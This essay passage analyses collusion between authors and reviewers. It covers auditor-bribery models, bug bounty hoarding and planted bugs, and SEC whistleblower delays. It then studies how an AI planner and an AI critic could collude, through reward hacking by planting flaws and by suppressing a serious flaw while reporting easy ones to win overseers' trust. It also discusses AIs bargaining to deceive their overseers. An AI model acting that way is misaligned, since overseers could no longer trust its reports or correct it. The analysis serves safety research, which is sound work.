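Their 1996 model has no honest outsider. Instead, two corruptible auditors examine the same agent at once. If their reports disagree, the auditor with evidence gets a reward and the other is punished. Suppose the agent's rent is $1,000. The agent has to bribe both auditors, so it can offer each at most $500. If the other auditor lies, an honest auditor gets a $600 reward, which is more than the bribe. If the other auditor tells the truth, a lying auditor gets a punishment worse than $500, which outweighs the bribe. Each auditor therefore does better by being honest in either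 case, and the reward is well below the $1,000 that a lone auditor would need.

Two auditors cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal could send the second only some of the time. If neither auditor knows who went first, raising the punishment does not rule out collusion, because auditors who expect each other to take bribes expect no punishment. Their solution is for the principal to occasionally tell the second auditor that another has already been there. That auditor then knows the first one lied and can collect a reward for saying so. After paying one bribe, the agent cannot afford to outbid the reward. For example, if the rent is $1,000 and the principal sends a second auditor half the time and tells half of those auditors about the first, a reward of $900 and a punishment worth more than $2,100 would meet their conditions.

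This works because every auditor in the model sees the truth perfectly. Critics of plans and software do not, and an honest one will often miss a flaw that another finds. If the managers punished whichever reviewer failed to report step 40, they would punish honest reviewers who missed it as well as bribed ones who kept quiet. Worse, if the contractor planted the erasure in an obscure place and told one reviewer about it, that reviewer would earn the reward and the honest one would be punished.

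Stopping suppression can also cost more than it saves. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) consider a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. A reward large enough to make dishonest auditors refuse a bribe also goes to the honest ones, who would have refused anyway. If most auditors are honest, the principal may prefer to pay less and tolerate some bribery.

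*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) comes closest to the trade-off between planting and suppression. In its model, the supervisor can forge evidence only with the agent's help, much as planting a flaw takes both author and critic. A reward for incriminating reports makes supervisors less willing to take bribes, but the principal then needs a further reward to stop the pair from forging evidence, and this gives the supervisor a way to extort money from innocent agents. Khalil and colleagues conclude that a principal should never tolerate extortion but may do best to tolerate some bribery, because having to pay a bribe still punishes an agent for bad behaviour.

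That conclusion does not apply well to the review of plans. A contractor who pays $1,500 to hide a mistake has a reason to make fewer mistakes. But in the model of Khalil and colleagues, the agent has already finished the work when the supervisor arrives, so a bribed report cannot make the output worse. In plan review, the managers have not yet moved their records, and they will erase the records if the reviewer takes the bribe.

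### Finding a partner and trusting them

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) warned that an engineer who worked on a software product could team up with an outside tester, create subtle flaws and have the tester report them "for mutual gain". He was responding to Stuart Schechter's proposed vulnerability market, in which a software company offers a reward that rises until somebody reports a flaw, then resets to a low level. Ozment objected that Schechter had largely ignored such collusion. He suggested some countermeasures but doubted that they could remove the risk completely. He reported no actual case, so this warning about incentives isn't evidence that anybody did it.

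Ozment adds that the danger exists without any bounty, since a competitor could always pay an engineer to put a defect into a product. A standing reward creates more opportunities and makes the deal easier to arrange, which lowers c in the model. The engineer no longer needs a rival company willing to commit sabotage, only a friend who can write a bug report. Schechter's market would also have let testers stay anonymous, to protect them from retaliation. That would make it harder to notice that a successful tester was a friend of the engineer.

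The partners may fail to cooperate even when the joint payoff is large enough to benefit both. The contractor has to plant the flaw before the reviewer can report it, and the reviewer can then keep the whole $1,000 instead of handing over the contractor's half. No court will enforce the agreement, and the contractor cannot complain to the managers without confessing. A contractor who expects the reviewer to keep the money will refuse to plant the flaw, even though the scheme would earn $450.

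Repeated dealing can deter the reviewer from keeping the contractor's share. In the equal split above, the reviewer expects to make $375 from each further scheme and could steal $500 once. If the contractor would never cooperate again after a theft, the reviewer does at least as well by paying when the chance of another scheme after each one is at least four in seven, or about 57%. This deterrent fails if both know which job will be their last. The reviewer will cheat on that job, so the contractor will not plant a flaw in it. The reviewer then has nothing to lose by cheating on the job before, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier scheme.

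A long partnership is also more profitable per flaw, because the pair have to find each other only once. Suppose the contractor plants ten flaws in one plan for a single arrangement cost of $50, each flaw has a separate 5% chance of exposing them, and they can be fined only once. Their expected gain is about $5,150, more than eleven times the gain from one flaw. This assumes each flaw costs the contractor the same $300. The contractor may well lose the next job after a plan with ten serious flaws, so the pair would do better to spread the flaws over several plans.

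To suppress a flaw, the partners may not need an agreement. Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that a monitor and an agent can collude without a secret contract if the monitor expects to profit from a continuing relationship and the agent can credibly threaten those profits. For example, a reviewer might criticize a contractor's plan less harshly in the hope that the contractor will recommend them for the next project, even though no money changes hands. Whether the threat is credible depends on how the principal interprets a quarrel between the two. If managers take a contractor's complaint as a sign that the reviewer is doing the job properly, the threat becomes less effective. Kofman and Lawarrée similarly warn that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly, and that their two-auditor scheme fails if the auditors can talk to each other.

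Partners also have to agree on a price, and an overseer can make that harder. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2016) studies an overseer who randomises a reviewer's reward so that the reviewer knows the amount but the contractor does not. Suppose a reported flaw would cost the contractor $1,000. If the reviewer's reward is known to be $550, the contractor offers slightly more, and the reviewer stays silent every time. If the reward is instead $200 or $900 with equal chances, the contractor can buy certain silence for about $900. Offering about $200 is cheaper on average, because the reviewer refuses half the time but the expected cost is only about $600. Half of the flaws therefore get reported, although the average reward is still $550 and even the higher reward is less than the contractor's loss. Ortner and Chassang caution that the best policy depends on what the colluders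 already know about each other, and old friends may tell each other the truth.

None of these difficulties arises if one person holds both roles. An author who reports planted flaws under a false name doesn't have to pay, persuade or fear a partner. That person keeps the whole joint payoff, and c falls to the cost of setting up an alias. If that cost is $10 and the chance of exposure is 2%, the gain in the first example rises from $450 to $550. Rules such as Mozilla's, which exclude whoever wrote the buggy code, address this case if the overseer can find out who is behind the name.

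Ozment describes how the software company itself could cheat. A company that has publicly committed a sum to rewards might no longer want to pay it out, and could have an intermediary report bugs the company already knew about until the fund was empty. The company would get its money back, and honest testers who had spent weeks on the product would lose their chance at a reward. Ozment thinks several things make this unattractive. If the company adds the bugs in updates, testers may notice that the updates are unusually bad, and putting the bugs in the product from the start would require planning the fraud before release.

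The company could also leave some bugs unfixed after its own staff had found them. A contractor could do the same for an allied reviewer. If the contractor noticed before handing over the plan that step 40 erases the records too early, they could leave the step alone and tell the reviewer about it. The pair would make the same $450 as from a planted flaw, and their collusion would be even harder to prove because the original mistake was an accident.

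## How does a critic gain by holding findings back?

Whether the contractor planted the erasure at step 40 or merely left it in, a reviewer who knows about it still has to decide when to report it. If the managers are likely to pay more next month, the reviewer may earn more by waiting. But if somebody else reports the flaw first, the finding becomes worthless.

### The waiting rule

Let R be the reward today, g the amount by which it rises each day, and h the chance that someone else finds and reports the flaw within the next day. That could be a rival critic or one of the overseer's own engineers. Reporting now earns R. Waiting a day earns R + g with probability 1 − h, and otherwise nothing. A critic who is indifferent to risk, and so cares only about the average result, waits as long as

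(1 − h)(R + g) > R

When g and h are small, this is almost the same as g > hR, so the critic waits while the daily rise exceeds the reward times the daily chance that a rival reports first.

Suppose a reward starts at $10,000 and rises by $50 a day. Waiting the first day risks $10,000 to gain $50, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival reporting the flaw that day is below 0.5%. If the daily chance is 0.25%, the critic should hold the finding until the reward reaches $20,000, which takes 200 days. Over that time, the critic has a 39% chance of losing the whole reward, and the average payment is about $12,100. Many people would refuse those odds for an extra $2,100, so a cautious critic will report earlier.

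A single large jump in the reward can tempt a critic to wait more than a slow rise would. In a second invented example, a critic can take $10,000 for a finding now or $50,000 at a contest in 90 days. Waiting earns more on average if the chance that no rival reports the flaw first is above one in five, which holds when the daily chance of a rival report is below about 1.8%. For a flaw found 30 days before the contest, the limit is about 5.2% a day, so critics have the most reason to hold back flaws they find shortly before a contest.

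If the reward is constant and the overseer pays for every valid finding, g is zero and even a small risk is a reason to report at once, though the critic might still take a few days to confirm the flaw or write a better report. But critics may gain by waiting if they expect the overseer to raise the reward soon. In July 2024 Google raised some rewards by 200%. A bug hunter who knew 30 days ahead would have gained by waiting unless the daily chance of a rival report was above about 3.6%. An overseer planning a large increase therefore has a good reason not to announce the date.

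Planted flaws are particularly easy to hold back, because the author can put them where rivals seldom look. Waiting can make an unprofitable scheme profitable. With a $1,000 reward and a $1,000 loss to the contractor, the pair in the earlier example lose $250 on average by planting a flaw. If they can hold it back until the frightened managers double the reward, without lowering their 90% chance of collecting, they gain $650 on average. The contractor can also tell the reviewer when the managers' engineers are about to inspect step 40, so the reviewer can wait until just before the inspection to report the flaw.

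### A reward that rises until somebody claims it

Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, proposed a vulnerability market with a built-in temptation to wait, since the reward rises until somebody reports a flaw and then resets. Ozment explains that a tester who waits may earn more but may also lose the finding to someone else, and that the company relies on this fear to pay less for reports. In return, the company accepts that some reports will arrive late.

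In Ozment's worked example, the reward starts at $100 and rises over time. A security flaw earns the full amount, and a minor quality defect earns a tenth of it. A tester who reports a minor defect after ten hours gets $11, and after fourteen days without a report the reward is $436. Ozment gives the rate as $1 a day, but these figures are correct only if the reward rises by $1 an hour. At $1 a day, it would be only $114 after fourteen days.

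When the reward for a security flaw grows by $1 an hour, a tester who finds the flaw at $100 gains by waiting another hour if the chance of a rival reporting it in that hour is below about 1%. At $436, the chance must be below about 0.23%. Waiting therefore becomes less attractive as the reward grows, provided that rivals keep searching and report what they find.

Ozment warns that testers could hold back their reports until the reward reached some minimum. Suppose four testers have found the same flaw when the reward is $436, and they agree to wait until it reaches $1,000 and then split it equally. Each will get $250 if everyone keeps the agreement, but any of them could report the flaw now and keep the whole $436. The agreement is therefore fragile unless the others can punish whoever breaks it.

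To discourage collusion, Ozment suggests keeping the number of testers secret and letting them stay anonymous. Testers who agree to delay their reports then can't be sure that their group includes everyone who might report, and they can't identify a member who breaks the agreement. The company should also be wary of services that seem helpful, such as an official discussion group, because testers could use them to make these agreements. When there are few testers, the company may want to publish a rough count to attract more, but an exact count would help testers collude.

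The anonymity used in this defence also hides the engineer's friend who reports planted flaws. Ozment gives no example of testers who had agreed to wait.

### Why report flaws one at a time?

A critic gains by drip-feeding findings when the overseer's rules pay more for findings spread out over time, as when the reward resets after each report and then grows until the next. Suppose a tester in Ozment's example knows of six security flaws when the reward is $436. Reporting all six at once earns $436 for the first and $100 for each of the others, for a total of $936. If the tester instead reports one now and another each week for five weeks, the later five earn $268 each and the total is $1,776.

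The extra $840 comes entirely from the five weeks' delay. Without rivals, a tester who reported five flaws now and the sixth in five weeks would earn the same $1,776. Spacing the reports lets the tester collect part of the rise every week, before a rival's report can reset the reward. Holding back only one flaw leaves fewer findings for rivals to take. Which is better depends on how likely rivals are to find these particular flaws.

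Drip-feeding keeps the company within the budget it should have expected. Ozment estimates that budget by multiplying the hourly rise in the reward by the length of the scheme and adding the starting reward for each flaw. The same formula gives the tester's total. But the company loses time, because it could have started fixing all six flaws on the first day.

The reset also discourages people from reporting small problems. In Schechter's scheme, even a minor defect returns the reward to $100, because one report may be related to another. When the reward is $436, a tester who reports a minor defect and then a security flaw gets $43.60 for the defect and $100 for the flaw. Reporting the flaw first earns $436 for the flaw and $10 for the defect. Anyone holding back a security flaw in the hope of a higher reward will therefore hold back minor defects too.

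Caps can create a similar incentive. If an overseer pays for at most two findings a month, a critic with six will want to spread them over three months. Google's kernelCTF programme invites researchers to demonstrate attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. At one stage, only the first submission for each long-term version of the kernel was eligible for a reward. A researcher with two working attacks would have had a reason to save one for the next version, if it was likely to work there too. This is an inference from the rule, and few researchers may have had an attack to spare.

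A critic whose employment lasts only while flaws keep appearing has the strongest reason to report them slowly. Suppose the per-round fee in the earlier example is $2,000, on top of the $1,000 per flaw. A reviewer who reports all six known flaws in the first round gets one more round, finds nothing in it, and earns $10,000 in total. One who reports a single flaw per round gets seven rounds and earns $20,000. With no rival reviewer, almost the only risks of waiting are that the managers' own staff find the flaws or that the weekend of the move arrives first.

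### How Google and Immunefi tried to discourage hoarding

Until 2015 Google held an annual contest called Pwnium, in which researchers demonstrated attacks on its Chrome software. The 2014 contest offered about $2.7 million in prizes. Researchers had one day to present their work at a security conference, and they had to have a complete chain of bugs, register in advance and hold a ticket to the venue.

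In *Pwnium V*, Willis (2015) announced that Google would replace the Pwnium contest with year-round rewards of up to $50,000, partly to remove the incentive for "bug hoarding". Willis, who worked on Chrome's security team, thought that anyone who found a good enough chain of bugs would very likely save it for the contest. Until then, users would remain at risk, and the researcher might lose the prize if somebody else found the same bugs.

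Willis described what researchers were likely to do but didn't count hoarded bugs. The announcement is therefore good evidence that people who ran a bounty considered hoarding a real problem, but it doesn't show how common hoarding was. Google also made the change to make entry easier and because participants, when asked, said they would like to be able to report all year. Ten years later, Wang and colleagues wrote that little was known about how incentives shape what bounties produce. Hoarding is especially hard to measure because usually only the critic knows when a finding was made.

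A reward can also rise without any contest. Immunefi runs bounties for projects that keep money in smart contracts (small programs on a blockchain). In the bounty for its own payment system, it offers 10% of the funds that a critical smart-contract flaw puts at risk, up to $50,000. It measures those funds when the researcher submits the report, so a researcher can earn more by waiting while customers deposit money. Immunefi pays at least $10,000 for such a flaw and says this minimum is meant to discourage researchers from withholding it.

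This minimum reduces the incentive to wait. Suppose a contract holds $20,000 and customers add $2,000 a day. Without a minimum, the reward would be $2,000 today and $2,200 tomorrow, so waiting would pay unless the daily chance of a rival report was above about 9%. With the minimum, the reward is $10,000 today and doesn't rise for 40 days. A researcher could still gain by waiting for several months, but only if the daily chance of a rival report was below about 0.8%.

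Once the funds at risk exceed $100,000, the reward begins to rise with every deposit, until it reaches the maximum at $500,000. Immunefi's minimum and maximum therefore remove most of the incentive to wait when a contract holds very little or a great deal, but not when it holds an amount in between.

### Waiting without the risk of losing the bounty

Hoarding is dangerous mainly because a rival may report the same finding first. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) analysed a case in which a hoarder can remove that danger. The hacker in its model hopes to turn a partial flaw into a theft, whereas the critics above want a larger bounty. Both must weigh a certain reward now against a larger gain later.

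Breidenbach and colleagues proposed running several independently written versions of a smart contract side by side. If the versions disagree, the system halts and automatically pays a bounty to whoever exposed the disagreement. A thief can steal the contract's money only by finding a flaw that makes every version fail in the same way. A hacker who has found a flaw in one version can claim the bounty immediately, or keep quiet and search for a rarer flaw that affects them all.

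Let B be the money in the contract, a the honest searchers' speed divided by the hacker's, and G the number of times more common it is for an input to break at least one version than to break them all. If the hacker gets nothing once an honest searcher has claimed the bounty, immediate disclosure pays better when

bounty > B / (aG + 1)

Breidenbach and colleagues estimate from an old NASA experiment that G averages about 4,400 for three versions. If the contract holds $1 million and the honest searchers together are as fast as the hacker, a bounty of about $227 would be enough. The estimate depends on how often separately written programs share mistakes, and that rate could be quite different for modern smart contracts.

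The calculation fails if the hacker can see an honest searcher's claim coming and get in first. On some blockchains, claims are visible before they become final, and a hacker can pay a higher fee to have a competing claim processed earlier. This is called front-running. If q is the chance of finding the larger flaw before anyone claims the bounty, the hacker who waits can now expect

qB + (1 − q) × bounty

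A hacker who withholds a flaw can gain more than the bounty whenever the contract holds more than that amount, so the hacker loses nothing by waiting. The usual precaution is for the searcher to publish a sealed version of the claim and open it later. This does not solve the problem, because the hacker already knows the flaw and can submit a sealed claim as soon as the honest one appears.

Breidenbach and colleagues solve this by disguising the sealed claim as an ordinary payment. The hacker then cannot tell when a rival has made a claim, and must keep paying deposits to be sure of claiming first. For a $100,000 bounty contested over a week, they calculate that a deposit of $278 per claim makes this kind of front-running unprofitable.

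A contractor who warns the reviewer that an engineer is about to check step 40 gives the reviewer much the same advantage, because the reviewer no longer has to guess how soon the engineer will find the flaw. But waiting is still somewhat risky unless the contractor can also see what rival critics are about to report.

### Whistleblowers who report late

The clearest official records of delayed reporting come from outside software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewards people who report violations of securities law. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), awards are between 10% and 30% of the penalties and repayments in a successful case, provided these total more than $1 million. These sums usually grow the longer a fraud continues, so a whistleblower can gain by delaying the report.

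The SEC cut a whistleblower's award in *In the Matter of the Claim for Award* (2015) because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report. Most of the illegal profit the offenders had to repay came from misconduct that occurred while the whistleblower knew of the problem but had not reported it. The SEC said it did not want people to delay and "receive greater awards due to the continued accrual of wrongful profits".

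The whistleblower still received more than $325,000. Awards are 10% to 30% of the sanctions, so the sanctions were probably between about $1.1 million and $3.3 million. Since most of the repayment came from the period of delay, an immediate report might have kept the sanctions below $1 million, too low for any award. This is only a possibility, because the SEC redacted the exact percentages.

The whistleblower argued that pressure to report quickly would lead to poor tips. The SEC replied that people can send a tip early and add evidence later, and that the whistleblower had not needed the extra time to understand the violation. It did treat the short delay as a mitigating factor, along with the whistleblower having seen only one violation and not knowing the full extent of the fraud.

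People sometimes delay reporting for better reasons than greed. In the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2020), the whistleblower had waited 45 months to report. The SEC reduced the award by less than its staff had recommended because the whistleblower had feared retaliation and had eventually tried to warn investors. It was less sympathetic about the seven months between the whistleblower's resignation and the report. The final award was over $1.7 million.

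The current rule, *Criteria for determining amount of award* in the eCFR, lets the SEC consider whether the whistleblower had a legitimate reason for the delay and whether they reported only after hearing of an investigation. A whistleblower who delays unreasonably also generally loses a presumption in favour of the full 30%, which applies when that maximum would be $5 million or less. In its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026), the SEC withheld the presumption for this reason and awarded about $1 million.

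Such cuts seem to be getting more common. In *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026), the law firm Outten & Golden counts eight reductions for delay in the 2025 fiscal year, up from three the year before. It describes prompt reporting as the main theme of the 2026 orders. In one of those orders, the SEC criticised a whistleblower for waiting at least 27 months, including about a year after learning of the reward programme and hiring a lawyer.

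Cutting a whistleblower's share for delay may not be enough to make waiting unprofitable. Suppose reporting a fraud today would lead to sanctions of $5 million, and that this amount grows by $500,000 a month. A whistleblower who reports immediately and receives 30% gets $1.5 million. After a year the sanctions are $11 million, so the whistleblower gets $2.2 million even if the SEC cuts the share to 20%. The SEC would have to cut it to about 13.6% to remove the gain. Since a sole whistleblower must get at least 10%, no permitted cut can remove the gain from a delay that more than triples the sanctions. The main risk for the whistleblower is then that someone else reports first.

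These orders show that people delayed reporting and that the delay could increase their awards, but not that anyone waited in order to be paid more. Whistleblowers risk their careers, which outside bug hunters normally don't, and fear can explain a long silence at least as well as the hope of more money.

### More duplicates, and Apple's cap

AI tools have made it quicker to find flaws in software, which changes both sides of the waiting rule. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported a recent increase in duplicate reports in its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). Outside researchers had also been racing its internal tools to find the same bugs, and Mozilla lengthened the period it reserves for those tools. Mozilla did not name AI as the cause, but many people using similar AI tools are very likely to find the same flaws often.

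More duplicates mean a higher h, the daily chance that someone else reports the flaw first. In the contest example, a daily chance of 0.5% makes the $50,000 prize worth about $31,800 on average to a critic who waits. At 3% a day, it is worth only about $3,200, much less than the $10,000 available immediately. The effect is probably strongest for flaws that a common tool can find in an afternoon. Subtle flaws that take unusual skill to find may still be fairly safe to hold back, as may flaws that a programmer has hidden for an ally.

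AI also lets one critic build up many more findings to hold back. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), the security start-up Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in Apple's macOS in three weeks. A critic with 50 findings can lose a few to rivals and still have most of them left, so they may take risks that someone with a single finding would avoid.

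Apple's limits on bug reports kept Bynario from submitting everything it had found. In June 2026 Apple capped how many reports a researcher could have open at once and introduced a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple was trying to control the number of AI-generated submissions, many about bugs that did not exist. Bynario reached the limit after five reports that year. MacRumors reports that one of the bugs Bynario then could not submit could have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac.

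In this case a cap reportedly delayed a serious finding, although the account comes largely from Bynario. Nothing suggests that Bynario was holding findings back on purpose, since it complained that it could not report. Apple says researchers can easily ask for a higher limit, and it contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story. So a researcher who asks promptly may lose little time.

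Caps like Apple's may also encourage strategic delay, though this is an inference. A critic with more findings than places would do best to start with those that would lose the most value by waiting, which depends on hR. Suppose one flaw would earn $5,000 and has a 5% daily chance of a rival report, while another would earn $20,000 and has a 0.5% chance. Waiting costs the critic about $250 a day on the first and $100 on the second, so the critic would use the last open place for the $5,000 flaw and hold back the more serious one.

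## Could an AI planner and an AI critic collude in this way?

Suppose the company replaces the contractor and the reviewer with two AI models. A planner writes the two hundred pages, and a critic searches them for flaws. The managers still verify each report, but a $1,000 fee would not work as a reward for the critic. Rewarding a model usually means giving it a score during training.

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is used only to make these adjustments. The model never holds it, so a critic that earns a point for reporting step 40 can't give half of it to the planner.

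In the human scheme only the joint payoff counts, because the reviewer can make up the contractor's loss. A planner's training normally responds to the planner's own score. Suppose the critic gets 1 point for each verified flaw, the planner loses 0.3 points, and the critic finds nine planted flaws in ten. Planting then raises their combined score by 0.6 on average, but it lowers the planner's, so training discourages it. The planner gains only if the trainer adds some of the critic's points to the planner's score. If w is the share added, planting pays the planner when

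0.9w > 0.3

which means that w must be more than a third.

Favours could partly replace money. If the trainer scores a long series of plans as a single attempt, a planner that accepts a small loss of reward now might get gentler criticism later. The two models would have to be paired repeatedly, as the contractor and the reviewer must be.

Training a model on a score also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the score. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) compares training with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making them aim at it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) disputes much of that essay but agrees on this point. So a planner might plant flaws because training has made such mistakes more common, or because the flaws serve some aim of its own.

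### Four premises

The argument that an AI planner and critic would collude to plant flaws needs four premises: the planner can make flaws that the critic will find, the critic can recognise them, both AIs gain, and the overseer cannot tell planted flaws from honest mistakes.

Colluding in this way doesn't require advanced abilities. A model that can write a sound migration plan can also write one without a backup step, and a critic that catches ordinary mistakes will catch the omission, whether or not it can tell that it was deliberate. The planner would need more information about its critic if it had to choose a flaw that this critic would find and the managers' other checks would miss.

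The managers would have no secret payments to trace, and a single planted flaw would look like any other mistake. But they could keep every message between the models and run the planner on the same task a thousand times, which nobody can do with a contractor.

| Arrangement | Can the planner make flaws the critic will find? | Can the critic recognise them? | Do both gain? | Can the overseer tell? |
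|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team score | Yes, even by accident | Yes, if it catches ordinary mistakes | Yes, if a repaired flaw adds more than it costs | Not from one flaw, perhaps from many runs |
| One model in both roles | Yes | Very likely, except where both roles have the same blind spot | Only if the trainer credits the whole exchange, or the model pursues the total | Not from one flaw, perhaps from many runs |
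| Separate models with opposed scores | Yes | Yes | Not in score | Not from one flaw, but planting earns the pair nothing |
| Aims beyond the score | Yes, on purpose | Yes, if it can predict the planner or communicate with it | Yes, if they want the same outcome or can strike a bargain | Hardest, since the models may behave well whenever they expect a test |

### Agreement, tacit coordination and habit

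In a deliberate agreement, the planner and the critic tell each other what they will do. In tacit coordination, they exchange no messages, and each acts on a prediction of the other's choice. For example, two friends who lose each other in a crowd may both walk to the main entrance because each expects the other to go there. Tacit coordination should be particularly easy for two copies of one model, since each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself.

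A habit doesn't require messages or predictions. The planner makes a certain kind of mistake and the critic reports it because training favoured runs in which this happened. Calling this collusion is a stretch, but the lack of intent doesn't help the managers. They would find nothing incriminating in the models' messages or reasoning, so they would have to look for a pattern in the mistakes.

### When the two share a score

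A developer might give both models the same score because only the quality of the final plan matters. If the score depends on nothing else, the pair gains nothing by planting flaws, because finding and repairing a planted flaw only makes the plan as good as it would have been without it. But suppose the pair gets 10 points for a sound final plan and 1 more for each verified flaw they repair. They then earn 10 points for a plan that is sound from the start, but 13 if they start with three easy mistakes and repair them.

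At first the planner makes such mistakes by accident, perhaps in one draft out of twenty. Those drafts score above average, so the algorithm makes similar ones more likely. After many rounds, the planner may leave out a backup step in most of its drafts, and the critic may have become very good at spotting missing backups. Quite weak models could acquire this habit because neither has to foresee anything or make an agreement, unlike the programmers in the Visual Studio Magazine story, who arranged their scheme over lunch.

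A real training method comes close to this arrangement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, train one model to answer users and another to criticise the answers. An answer scores 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and otherwise 0. The critic's main reward is the change in this score when the first model revises its answer. The critic earns 1 when a bad answer becomes good and loses 1 when a good answer becomes bad, so it can gain this reward only if the first answer is bad.

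Zhang and colleagues write the goal of training as the sum of both models' rewards. We use α for the weight on the critic's improvement reward and ignore the smaller rewards for correct labels and formatting. A good first answer adds 1 to the sum, and a bad first answer that gets fixed with the critic's help adds 1 + α. A pair that maximised the sum would always start with a bad answer and then fix it.

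In practice, Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this. The algorithm updates each model on its own reward, and it trains the first model on a mixture of first answers and final revisions. A bad first answer selected for training scores 0, however good the revision is. They chose the mixture because it worked better than training on either kind of answer alone, but it also discourages the first model from planting flaws.

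They also found that most first answers were already good towards the end of training, so the critic had little to practise on. Human testers had the same problem when accidental bugs ran low. But this critic cannot write bad answers itself, and the model that can would get no reward for doing so.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a stricter reward for critics. The critic earns it only if it identifies a real weakness, the author follows the advice, and the work improves in that respect. A planted flaw would meet all three conditions. But the method also trains the author on its successful revisions, which should discourage planting by making later first drafts more like the revised ones. Because the method trains the critic for one particular author and updates the two in turn, the critic should become unusually good at spotting that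 author's flaws, whether accidental or planted.

A high number of repairs would also be poor evidence of the critic's skill. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a critic rewarded only for the author's later improvement did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When one model plays both roles

A developer could instead train a single model to write plans and to criticise them. Whether training then rewards planting flaws depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. With the scores from the first example, a planted flaw lowers the planner's score by 0.3 points and raises the critic's by 0.9 on average. If the algorithm credits each role separately, it makes the faulty step less likely. If it adds the scores together and credits everything the model wrote in the exchange, the total is +0.6 and the faulty step becomes more likely. The second method turns two separate scores into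 a team score, perhaps without the developer noticing.

Even with separate credit, what the model learns in one role can affect the other, because the algorithm adjusts the same model for both. A model that learns to spot missing backups as a critic may carry that knowledge into planning. It could then leave out backups either less often or more often, and the scoring rule alone doesn't determine which.

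The developer would have a different problem if the model came to pursue its total score across both roles. It could then plant flaws as the planner and report them as the critic, like a programmer who reports their own bugs under a false name.

### When one model's gain is the other's loss

*RLAC* (2025) describes a training method in which the author and the critic have opposed scores. In one of its tasks, the author writes a short biography and the critic picks out a claim that is probably wrong. An external tool then checks the claim. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets 1 and the author gets 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

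The two scores always add up to 1, so the author and critic cannot raise their total by planting an error, which only moves a point from the author to the critic. If the critic stays silent about a real error, the point goes to the author instead. Taking turns doesn't help either, because they share a hundred points over a hundred rounds whatever they do, so any scheme that gives one of them more gives the other less.

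In the model of the human scheme, this is the point where the reward exactly equals the author's loss. The managers could never reliably make the two equal, but a trainer can by choosing both numbers.

Rewarding the author for repairs can easily upset this balance. Suppose the author loses 1 point for each error, but the trainer also gives it 1.2 points for repairing one. Each planted error then earns the critic 1 point and the author a net 0.2, so both models again gain from planting errors. The company in the Visual Studio Magazine story made this mistake when it paid programmers to fix bugs.

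Opposed scores also don't help when the critic is unable to detect a flaw. *RLAC* starts both models from the same base model, so they may miss some of the same flaws. If neither model detects that step 40 will erase the records, the managers get no warning, just as if a reviewer had been bribed to stay silent.

### Easy findings and unearned trust

A model with an aim beyond its score might accept a lower score to achieve it. Suppose the planner and the critic both want to get a plan approved that contains something the managers would reject if they understood it. Their best strategy might combine planting with suppression. The planner would plant several easy, harmless flaws, and the critic would report those but not the serious one. They would do this to make the managers trust the critic, and hardly at all for the points.

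To see how much this could raise the managers' trust in the critic, suppose they at first think the critic is as likely to be careless as thorough. They expect a thorough critic to report at least five flaws in a plan of this length 80% of the time, and a careless one only 10% of the time. After five verified reports, they should be about 89% confident that the critic is thorough. But if the planner has supplied five easy flaws, a careless critic would report them as often as a thorough one, so the managers' estimate should stay at 50%.

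Five repairs also make the plan look as if it has survived a hard review. An honest planner and critic could mislead the managers in the same way if the planner often made small mistakes and the critic was good only at finding those.

Two models with different aims would need something to trade. Yudkowsky gives an example in which one AI designs advanced machinery and another checks its designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both do better by deceiving the people in charge. In a simpler version, the design contains a new AI, and the checker can see that this AI will divide the universe between them.

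This brings back something like money, since the designer gives the checker a share of the outcome in return for silence. It also solves the contractor and reviewer's problem of trusting each other, because the design carries out the bargain without a court. But this is an example of suppression, and Yudkowsky does not discuss a designer that plants flaws to make its checker look good. The link between the two schemes is a conjecture.

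### Would capable models side with each other?

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to make such bargains. He thinks twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code and so cannot join the bargain. Playing AIs off against each other would stop working once they could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. This would be an extreme form of tacit coordination, with no messages for an overseer to intercept.

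Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued later in 2022 that developers can readily avoid collusion of this kind. He says collusion is difficult when there are many systems with different training histories and opposed objectives, when they have few channels of communication and little shared knowledge of the situation, and when they make single decisions without a later round. It is also harder if one defector can ruin the scheme. Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. For example, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more consistent results.

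Both the number and the variety of critics matter. In a hypothetical panel of ten, if each critic independently has a 90% chance of staying silent about a flaw, all ten will stay silent only about 35% of the time. If the ten are copies that always make the same choice, the chance remains 90%. Drexler accepts that copies may support each other's deceptions and says that, for some purposes, an overseer should treat several copies as a single source.

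Drexler's argument does little to reassure a company with one planner and one critic. It requires only that some arrangement prevents collusion, and this one lacks most of the features he recommends. The company has only two models, which may share a base model, and the critic reads everything the planner writes. If they work together on every plan, they also interact repeatedly.

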